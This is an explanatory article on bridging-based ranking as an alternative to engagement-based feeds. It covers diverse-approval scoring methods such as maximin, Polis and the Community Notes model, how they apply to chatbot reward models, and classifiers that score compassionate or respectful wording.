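# Bridging-based ranking and prosocial language in social media and chatbots

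## What problem is bridging meant to solve?

Bridging-based ranking orders content, such as the posts in a social media feed, to reward what builds understanding and trust across a social divide. Most large platforms instead use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to click, reply, share or keep watching. A related approach moves posts up the feed if they use prosocial language, meaning wording that shows concern or regard for others and makes constructive exchange more likely. Researchers developed both ideas for social media, and some have since applied them to chatbots, where software scores answers rather than posts.

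### How a feed chooses posts

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, reports that Twitter (renamed X in 2023) receives about 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. To narrow these down, the platform removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user, and ranks them.

Engagement comes in at the ordering step. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes the core of most platforms' ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates. For each candidate post, software estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

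score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The estimates are based mostly on how often the user has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this one. In April 2023, Twitter's estimates covered ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

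In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In a made-up example with weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. An insult aimed at the other party has only a 3% chance of a like but a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.27, or 0.30, and ranks above the photo. The formula doesn't account for why somebody replied. X has since published newer code, built on the AI model Grok, but according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the system still predicts a user's reactions from past likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes.

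Companies rank feeds by engagement because it keeps people coming back. Cunningham estimates that, compared with unranked feeds, ranking raises daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long run and time spent by 10% or more. When Meta gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, their time on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. No mature feed ranks by engagement alone, though. Platforms add hundreds of adjustments, many of them to push down spam and misleading headlines, which get clicks but drive users away over time.

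### Why hostility does well

Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a feedback loop. People pay attention when someone warns of a dangerous enemy, whether or not the warning is true. That attention registers as engagement, which the ranking rewards by showing the warning to more people. Anyone who wants money, status or power therefore has a reason to write more such warnings. Ovadya worries most about politicians and journalists, because few people see their calmer material.

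The first link in that loop has decent support. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that hostility toward the other political side was associated with higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but warned that the result was only a correlation. Stalinski, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube at random for six weeks. Seeing fewer toxic posts led people to spend less time on those platforms, see fewer adverts and shift some of their attention to platforms that the extension did not cover. It also made their own posts less toxic. Many platforms rely on a definition from Google's Jigsaw unit, which describes a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave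 a discussion. Cunningham noticed that this wording assumes rudeness is bad for business, whereas Stalinski's results suggest the opposite.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the ranking algorithm, since people may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. To separate these two causes, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a random, mixed order. They reported whether each tweet was political, how partisan it was, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel about each political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

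| What participants rated | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
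| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. Researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 would make the average tweet in the engagement-based feed about as partisan as one at the 59th percentile of the chronological feed. A shift of 0.75 would take it to the 77th percentile. The anger figures are large for this field, and the effects on how readers felt about the other side are modest.

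Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets as less worth seeing than the ones they would have got in plain time order (last row of the table). This matters as much as the anger, because economists often trust what people do (revealed preference) over what they say in surveys (stated preference), and would infer that people like a feed more if they use it more. Epstein and colleagues found something similar on X in autumn 2024 when they compared the values expressed in posts with the values that 715 users professed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm amplified from those accounts ran slightly against them (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. Replies are a plausible cause, since people often reply to what they object to, but Epstein and colleagues have not tested that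 causally.

Ranking posts by what users say they want can make a feed more pleasant for each of them without improving relations between them, which is probably the best argument for making bridging a separate goal. Milli and colleagues hypothetically re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The evidence is limited, since twenty tweets is a tiny pool and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided this one-sided filtering.

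The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling. Above all, the researchers recorded how people felt just after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last.

### What remains in dispute

The lasting harm that most worries researchers is affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy. Two neighbours can want opposite tax rates and still trust each other. Surveys commonly measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

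Whether feeds widen that gap is an open question. Switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election did not detectably change their polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect on affective polarization, although turning the algorithm on shifted some political opinions to the right. When experiments do find effects from changing a feed, the effects can be very small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a pooled reduction in polarization of 0.027 standard deviations, which would be less than one point if people's scores had a standard deviation of 30 points.

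Defenders of the feedback-loop account reply that these experiments cannot detect how ranking changes what people post, because they change the feeds of only some users for weeks or months while everyone else posts as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that weak short-term effects on readers can therefore coexist with serious damage to the wider supply of information. The reply is reasonable, but the evidence is weakest for effects on supply. Stalinski's finding that people post less toxic material when they see less of it hints that supply responds, but it concerns ordinary users over six weeks, not politicians over a decade. Ovadya concedes that scholars disagree about how far recommendation systems cause division, and that cable news and radio may have done more in the United States. The report assumes that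 the choice of ranking system makes some difference.

### The proposal

Ovadya proposes keeping the ranking but changing what it rewards. Suppose a green user opens the feed on a network with a green party and a blue party. Engagement-based ranking promotes posts that similar users liked, in practice other greens, and ignores how the blues reacted. Bridging-based ranking puts a post that people in both parties liked at the top, even if a blue wrote it, and moves the post that most sharply splits the parties to the bottom.

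Many critics of engagement-based ranking would rather go back to a chronological feed. The audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that this would help somewhat, since the time-ordered tweets were less hostile. Ovadya objects that time order is itself a ranking rule, one that rewards frequent posting. It also doesn't reduce the appeal that sensational material already has. Messaging services such as WhatsApp show messages in time order, and there are signs of similar trouble there in Kenya, India and Brazil. A chronological feed also can't determine which video YouTube should suggest next, or offer anything to a new user who follows nobody. Ovadya thinks that letting users pick their own ranking systems would give them more control, but that politicians who gain from outrage would still gain from it.

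A year later, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) gave a fuller definition in *Bridging Systems*. They use "bridging" for anything that increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so makes room for people to argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. They treat bridging as a matter of degree, and the same feed could bridge or polarize depending on how much weight its designers give to bridging.

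They stress that agreement is not the aim. Conflict is a normal part of democratic life, and they borrow from peacebuilding the idea of "conflict transformation", which means improving how people fight over an issue without settling it for them. For example, a supporter and an opponent of gun control might both learn that the other side's views are less extreme than they had supposed, yet keep their own positions on guns. Bridging also differs from adding opponents' posts to people's feeds in the hope of broadening their minds. Ovadya cites evidence that this can make polarization worse.

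It is unclear how much a platform would lose by adopting bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that giving more weight to bridging means giving less to engagement, but they leave open how much the two conflict in practice. Ovadya hopes that bridging would save platforms money on moderation, improve their brands and perhaps increase use in the long run. Stalinski's results are a reason for doubt, at least about the short run.

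### Approval and wording

The definition is about effects on people, which a ranking system cannot observe when it orders a list, so it has to use a measurable proxy. Ovadya and Thorburn discuss several proxies, and most later work has taken one of two approaches.

One approach, called diverse approval, is to measure who approves of an item. Software looks at likes or ratings and gives an item a high score only when people from groups that usually disagree all approve of it. Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate notes on other people's posts, works roughly this way. The software does not have to understand the text, which Ovadya considers a major advantage because the places where feeds may do the most harm often use languages that software handles badly. The method does need enough ratings from each side.

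The other approach is to measure how a post is worded. A classifier, which is a program trained on examples that people have labelled, estimates how far the post shows qualities such as compassion, respect or careful reasoning. It can score a post before anyone has reacted to it, but the score doesn't show whether people on the other side of an argument would welcome what the post says.

A post can win approval across political divides without being respectfully worded, and a respectfully worded post can fail to win that approval. Suppose someone in a politically mixed town writes: "The idiots who run the water company poisoned our river and gave themselves bonuses. Crooks, every one of them." People on the left and right may both approve, even though the post is insulting. Now suppose a nurse writes about caring for a patient who had an abortion, says how much she respects friends who disagree,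 asks them to tell her what she has missed, and concludes that the law should allow the procedure. Her wording is compassionate, curious and personal, but the post fails a test of diverse approval because supporters of abortion rights will probably approve of it and most opponents will not.

### From feeds to chatbots

A chatbot has no feed to sort, but its training includes a step much like ranking. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then collect preference data: people see two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they think better. From many such comparisons the developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings. It gives each answer a number, and in the usual set-up the difference between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

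chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

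The usual set-up pools all the raters' votes, which can hide a divide between them. Suppose 70 of 100 raters lean toward one party and 30 toward the other, and they compare a slanted answer with a balanced one. If 90% of the larger group prefer the slanted answer and 90% of the smaller group prefer the balanced one, the slanted answer wins by 66 votes to 34. The reward model will score it higher, and training will push the chatbot toward it. A developer who wanted a bridging chatbot could keep track of which side each rater is on and reward answers that both sides approve of. A developer who cared about prosocial language could instead score the wording of the answers, without knowing the raters' politics.

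## How can approval across a divide be turned into a score?

A developer who wants to reward approval from both sides, in a feed or in a chatbot's training, needs a score for each item. The developer can calculate it from the same records used to measure engagement, which show who liked, upvoted or rated what. If the developer also knows which side each person is on, a one-line formula is enough. If not, software has to infer the sides from the ratings, and the assumptions it uses can change which item scores highest.

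### Scoring with known groups

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give formulas for ranking online comments. Total approval counts everyone who approves of an item:

total approval = number of users who approve

They treat this as the engagement score, because on a real platform "approving" usually means liking or upvoting. Their simplest measure of diverse approval, the maximin score, works out the approval rate inside each group and keeps the lowest:

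maximin score = lowest value, across groups, of (approvers in the group ÷ members of the group)

The name comes from maximizing a minimum. Ranking by this score puts first the item that does best with whichever group likes it least. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations in which people write short statements and vote on each other's, multiplies the rates instead:

product score = approval rate in group 1 × approval rate in group 2 × …

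Suppose a network has 120 left-leaning and 80 right-leaning users, and they react to three posts as follows.

| Post | Left approvers (of 120) | Right approvers (of 80) | Total approval | Left rate | Right rate | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 4 | 112 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 60 | 44 | 104 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| C | 6 | 72 | 78 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

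Total approval ranks A first, even though 76 of the 80 right-leaning users did not approve of it. Maximin and the product both rank B first and score A and C equally, since A has more fans than C only because the group that favors it is larger. Nearly half the network still did not approve of B, and the scores don't measure whether the others loved it or merely didn't mind it.

The minimum and the product of the groups' approval rates usually agree, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that they track each other closely on votes from Polis. But Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that the two can rank statements differently when groups differ in size. For example, one group might have 70 people and the other 30, with 60 of the 100 approving of a statement. If 42 of the approvers are in the larger group and 18 in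 the smaller, the rate is 0.60 in both, so the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.36. If 30 are in each group, the rates are 0.43 and 1.00, so the minimum and the product are both 0.43. The minimum therefore favours equal approval rates, while the product favours equal numbers of approvers, which creates the most pairs of people who agree across the divide (900 pairs against 756).

In that example the minimum seems safer, since it's odd to prefer a statement that most of the larger group does not approve of. But it counts only the lower rate, so a statement with rates of 0.50 and 0.95 scores the same as one with rates of 0.50 and 0.55. Under maximum equal approval, a related target for chatbots, the best answer is the one that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible.

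Any of these formulas can mislead when a group has cast few votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the documentation for the Polis score, recommends adding 1 to a group's "agree" votes and 2 to its total votes before dividing. A statement with no votes then gets 0.5, and one with two "agree" votes out of two gets 0.75 instead of 1. The Polis score multiplies the groups' results so that even one small, united group can keep a statement's score low. Multiplying also lowers scores as the number of groups grows. If every group approves a statement at 80%, it scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

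The choice of denominator also affects the score. Revel and colleagues divide by everyone in the group, while Polis divides by the people who voted. If an engagement-based feed showed post A to only five right-leaning users and four of them liked it, its approval rate on the right would be 5% by the first method and 80% by the second. The 5% mostly reflects how few right-leaning users saw the post. The 80% comes from five people the algorithm picked because they seemed likely to enjoy it. A platform could get a better estimate by showing some posts to a random sample from each side.

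Each formula scores one item at a time, so a top-ten list could leave a large group with nothing that any of its members likes. A rule called justified representation prevents this.

### Inferring viewpoints from ratings

Community Notes does not ask its raters about their politics. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Twitter built for the program when it was still called Birdwatch. The data form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, but most cells are empty because each rater rates only a small fraction of the notes.

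Matrix factorization, a standard technique in recommender systems, describes each rater and each note with a few numbers, and chooses those numbers so that together they come close to the ratings that do exist. In the Birdwatch model, the prediction has four parts:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater intercept adjusts for leniency, since some people approve of almost everything. The rater and note factors represent viewpoint, and their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. A note with a factor near zero gets about the same reaction from raters of all viewpoints. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

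The software finds the line along which raters differ most consistently and uses it as the viewpoint scale, without a preset meaning. In practice, the scale resembles left against right. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) notes that reversing every sign on the scale would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a positive factor does not indicate a particular camp.

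Wojcik and colleagues use only the note intercept, as a single score for everyone, whereas an ordinary recommender system would use the whole prediction to show each person what they will like. In their version, a note counts as helpful at 0.40 or above and as not helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

To see why the intercept differs from an average, suppose that the global mean and the rater intercepts are zero, and that 90 per cent of raters are at +1 and the rest at −1.

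| Note | Intercept | Factor | Prediction for a rater at +1 | Prediction for a rater at −1 | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 | 0.74 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.58 |

(The model does not confine its predictions to the range from 0 to 1, hence the −0.7.)

Ranking by average rating would put X first, because the large majority at +1 loves it, but ranking by intercept puts Y first. Subtracting the viewpoint part from each of X's ratings always leaves 0.1: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for a rater at +1, and −0.7 + 0.8 = 0.1 for a rater at −1. Another thousand enthusiastic raters at +1 would raise X's average but leave its intercept at 0.1, provided the software has estimated the factors correctly.

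### What regularization does

The software has to estimate the intercepts and factors at the same time, and often several combinations fit the ratings equally well. For example, suppose only raters at +1 have seen a new note, and they rate it 0.6 higher than their leniency would predict. Those ratings fit a good note (intercept 0.6, factor 0) as well as they fit one that merely flatters the raters' side (intercept 0, factor 0.6).

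Regularization settles it by charging a price for large numbers. The software looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. If the raters' positions stay fixed and the prediction has to be exactly 0.6, the new note gets the smallest penalty, 0.009, with an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5. Putting all 0.6 into the intercept would raise the penalty to 0.054. If raters at −1 then also rate the note 0.6 above their usual level, a positive factor would lower the prediction for them, so the only exact fit is an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of zero. The note therefore gets its high score only once people across the scale have approved of it. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they would rather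 miss some good notes than show bad ones.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that in the current version it has roughly the same effect as giving every note nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. Suppose a note's ratings average 0.6 after the software removes the effects of raters' leniency and viewpoint. With ten ratings, its intercept is 0.6 × 10/19, or about 0.32, which is below the 0.40 needed to pass. With twenty ratings, the intercept is 0.6 × 20/29, or about 0.41, so the note passes.

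Perversely, an extra vote in favour can push a borderline note back below the threshold. If a supporter's rating has only 0.2 left after those adjustments, it pulls the average down. An extra approval can't lower the maximin score when the groups are fixed and each group's approvals are divided by its full membership, since it never lowers a group's approval rate.

Wojcik and colleagues ran the model twice. After the first pass, they gave notes provisional labels and removed raters who had matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters cut about half of the raters and ratings, and the second pass produced the final scores. The 66% threshold presumably removes careless and malicious raters, but it also removes some honest people who often disagree with the consensus.

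### Where the middle lies

The example of notes X and Y took for granted that zero on the viewpoint scale is neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone can't establish this. Anyone can slide the neutral point along the scale, adjust the note intercepts to compensate, and end up with exactly the same predictions for every rater and every note. Applied to X and Y, the adjustment gives these intercepts:

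| Where the neutral point sits | Intercept of X | Intercept of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the two camps | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.8, the position of the average rater | 0.74 | 0.58 |

If neutral means "the average rater", the intercepts turn into the plain averages and X wins again. The software has to pick some row of this table, and regularization makes the pick. Gamba and colleagues show that it lands between the true neutral point and the average rater. In their simulations with equal penalties on note intercepts and rater factors, it landed roughly halfway when the average rater was only moderately off-centre. At the halfway point Y still beats X, but X has gone from 0.10 to 0.42 and would clear the 0.40 threshold. (The current system would probably stop it anyway, because, according to Laprevotte, it also requires a note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.)

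A lopsided pool of raters tilts the scores, though less than it would tilt a simple vote. A heavier penalty on note intercepts moves the neutral point back toward the true one, so the five-to-one ratio in Community Notes should help. How much it helps in practice is uncertain, because the proof assumes that helpful notes are equally common on both sides, and Gamba and colleagues tested it on simulated ratings, not on X's data. They also question whether a true neutral point exists. If it doesn't, engineers who set the penalties while tuning a model are deciding whose perspective counts as the middle.

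Outside information can determine the scale. Gamba and colleagues suggest having experts label some notes, checking whether a note cites sources, or requiring high approval from each side separately, as maximin does. The last option requires knowing which side each person is on.

### Four ways to find the sides

The most transparent method is to ask people which group they belong to. Remesh, a platform that hosts large online dialogues, usually works with groups that the organizers define in advance. Anyone with the vote counts can then check by hand a proposal's maximin score, which is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. But people may refuse to answer or answer falsely, and privacy law may limit what a platform can ask. The organizers may also ask about the wrong divide. In a dispute between landlords and tenants, a proposal could score well with both Democrats and Republicans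 even though most tenants oppose it.

Polis avoids that mistake by drawing its groups from the votes in the conversation. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each statement, which the software records as +1, −1 or 0. If someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it. Principal component analysis then reduces the votes to two dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as possible, so that people who vote alike end up close together on a map. The k-means algorithm sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the middle of its group, and repeating both steps. Polis tries this with two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

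Those groups are less reliable than they look on the maps. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the published groups from the votes, partly because the software builds each update on the one before. Because Polis always forms two to five groups, it will also divide a crowd that has no real division, and it can't report six camps where six exist. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that its product score can vary a good deal with the choice of groups. Ovadya and Thorburn add that clusters may reflect harmless differences, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Bridging a difference like that would not improve political trust.

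Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division. They propose splitting the participants by whether they approve of a given statement, scoring all the other statements across that split, repeating this for every statement, and averaging the results. In one version, a statement's score rises for each pair of people who approve of it, and rises more if the two usually disagree. This seems an improvement for consultations, where people vote on many statements about one topic. In their tests, it also handled missing votes better than Polis's method.

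A continuous scale, as in Community Notes, has no group boundaries, so the software never has to assign a moderate to a camp. Its weakness, besides the uncertain neutral point, is that a single scale may miss some divides. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second viewpoint factor barely improved predictions, but they had only about 124,000 ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, repeated the exercise with 213 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives might disagree about nearly everything to do with vaccines. If both call a vaccine note helpful, they have bridged a real divide, but a model with one scale places them at the same point.

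Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most sharply over trust. This gap does not prove that the system made mistakes, since a note that splits people over trust is arguably not a bridging note, and some of these notes may be less helpful. But in the one-scale model, the notes that split raters over trust appear weakly polarized and unpopular, even though one side of the trust divide supports them.

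The remaining option is to predict approval instead of collecting it. A developer could ask a language model what share of left-leaning and right-leaning readers would approve of a text, then enter both estimates in the maximin formula. This would work before anyone has voted, and could score thousands of a chatbot's draft answers at little cost. Like the classifiers that score compassionate or respectful wording, the model would process the text itself, but it would still be predicting approval.

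The model may predict a stereotype, such as that all conservatives oppose a carbon tax, or have too little data on a small group to predict its views well. Training a chatbot against these predictions would make the problem worse, because it would favour any answer that the model overrates. Checking the predictions against votes from real people on each side would catch some of these errors, but would reduce the savings from using a model.

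Remesh already uses a milder form of prediction. Participants in a dialogue can't vote on every statement, so its software infers the missing votes from the ones they cast. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards used against mistakes in this step when much depended on the outcome.

### Maximin among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

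Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, to find statements that peacebuilders on all sides could support. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three groups. They feared that using only two groups would marginalize Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side.

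Each group first held its own dialogue, partly to build trust. Participants named the "red lines" they would not cross themselves and those they would not accept from the other side, and the organizers shared the results between groups. About 120 people then joined a common dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They answered questions in their own words and voted on each other's answers, and the software inferred the missing votes.

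Maximin suited this setting because the organizers expected unequal turnout and did not want to turn people away to balance the groups. A group of 20 has as much influence on the lowest approval rate as a group of 60. The team kept every statement whose lowest rate passed a threshold. But the calculation could also include groups defined by age, gender or religiosity, and with so many groups, one wrong estimate could exclude a good statement. As a safeguard, the team also ran the Community Notes model and added the statements that had a high intercept and a factor near zero.

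GPT-4 models condensed the surviving statements into a short list, and speakers of each language reviewed the wording. Then all the participants voted on the final list, with no inferred votes, so that software errors could not be mistaken for agreement. At least 84% of every group agreed or strongly agreed with each of the ten statements the team published.

Maximin measures how widely people accept a statement, but it is a poor guide to how much they care about it. Participants also ranked the statements, and their rankings differed from the maximin order. Among the five demands to world leaders, "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" ranked first, with a lowest approval rate of 92%. The demand to include civil society groups in peace talks had the highest such rate, 94%, but ranked fourth. Among the five messages to people in the region, a call to end the occupation and the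 expansion of settlements ranked second, even though it had the lowest rate of all, 84%.

The high percentages came from peacebuilders who had volunteered, not a cross-section of Israelis and Palestinians, and the team published only a selection of the results. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether experienced mediators would have found the same common ground without the software.

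Konya and colleagues also warn that bland or abstract statements win agreement from all sides more easily than specific ones, so a score built on approval alone may favour statements too vague to act on. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it bridged in four Polis datasets. But a statement can be bland without being ambiguous. At least 93% of each group supported "We all must condemn violence and promote human dignity", which is clear enough but commits nobody to very much.

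## How can software recognise compassionate or respectful language?

Software that scores wording needs only the text, not votes. The best-known tool is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to help websites find toxic comments. A newspaper's website sends Perspective a comment, and it returns a number between 0 and 1. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

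In April 2024, Jigsaw added experimental scores for seven features of wording, which it calls bridging attributes. Suppose people are arguing online about a plan to close a shopping street to cars. Comments with each attribute might look like this:

| Attribute | What Jigsaw's definition covers | Made-up comment |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | Mentioning interests, motives or outlooks that the writer shares with another person or group | "You cycle and I run a shop, but we both want this street to be busy." |
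| Compassion | Identifying with other people's feelings, or showing concern or support for them | "I'm sorry. It must be frightening to watch your takings fall." |
| Curiosity | Asking questions or seeking clarification to understand a person or idea better | "Would the ban stop your deliveries all day, or only in the mornings?" |
| Nuance | Bringing in several points of view, or adding useful detail or context | "It would be safer for children, but harder for people who can't walk far." |
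| Personal story | Supporting a claim with a personal experience or story | "My father uses a wheelchair, and the last closure kept him at home for a month." |
| Reasoning | Making specific or well-argued points, without disrespect or provocation | "Most shoppers come by bus, so moving the bus stop would hurt more than losing the car park." |
| Respect | Showing deference or appreciation, or acknowledging another person's validity | "You know this street better than I do, and I can see why you object." |

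These definitions cover kindness and thoughtfulness toward anyone, including people on the writer's own side. For example, "My heart goes out to everyone in our party after what those people did to us" is compassionate toward the writer's allies but hostile to their opponents. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) worked with Jigsaw on training data. *Annotator in the Loop*, their paper, defines respect more narrowly, as courtesy toward views that differ from the writer's own. Jigsaw's published definition doesn't require a difference of views, so "Great point, I completely agree" can count as respectful. A thread may therefore score highly just because everyone in it was already on the same side.

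### From raters' judgements to a score

*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) includes Jigsaw's documentation of how it built three early classifiers. Three to ten raters read each comment and ticked the attributes they saw in it. The share who ticked an attribute became the comment's label, so a comment that six of ten raters found constructive got a label of 0.6. Jigsaw then trained a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on thousands of these comments to predict what share of raters would see an attribute in a new comment.

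The score therefore estimates what share of people would notice an attribute, not how strong it is. A routine "thank you" and a moving tribute both get a label of 1 if all ten raters recognize them as respectful. A subtly kind comment gets 0.5 if only half of the raters notice the kindness.

The method depends on raters having a similar idea of what "compassion" or "curiosity" means, and at first they didn't. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues ran two pilot studies, each with 40 crowd workers, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

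alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the first pilot, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, depending on the attribute. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

The researchers then took a slower approach, hiring two groups of four annotators through a staffing agency. They chose people who could clearly explain their labelling decisions in a 30-minute interview. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, in which the annotators argued over examples and the researchers revised the definitions in response. The annotators then worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour, and met a researcher every week to discuss hard cases. Together they labelled 11,973 comments that readers had posted on news sites between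 2015 and 2017. They looked for four of the bridging attributes, as well as alienation (treating people as inferior or as outsiders) and moral outrage.

| Attribute | Alpha, earlier crowd raters | Alpha, trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Respect | no data | 0.489 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

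Training and discussion probably helped, but the choice of comments may also explain some of the gains. The earlier figures come from a separate labelling job, and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues had used software to select comments more likely to contain the attributes, which are rare. The new figures are still low. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67.

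Agreement doesn't make the annotators right, since people who meet every week may come to share the same blind spots. Of the seven who answered questions about their background, six described themselves as liberal and one preferred not to say. All seven had university degrees and lived in or around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. One said it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. "I'll pray for you" may sound caring to one reader and condescending to another, so the lack of self-described conservatives is a serious gap in a tool that is supposed to help left and right talk to each other. Jigsaw reduced this gap by also training its classifiers on rated comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

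### How closely the scores match the raters

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comment that has the attribute, according to the raters, than to one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a classifier gives three compassionate comments scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives three that are not compassionate scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a compassionate comment with one that is not. The classifier scores the compassionate comment higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

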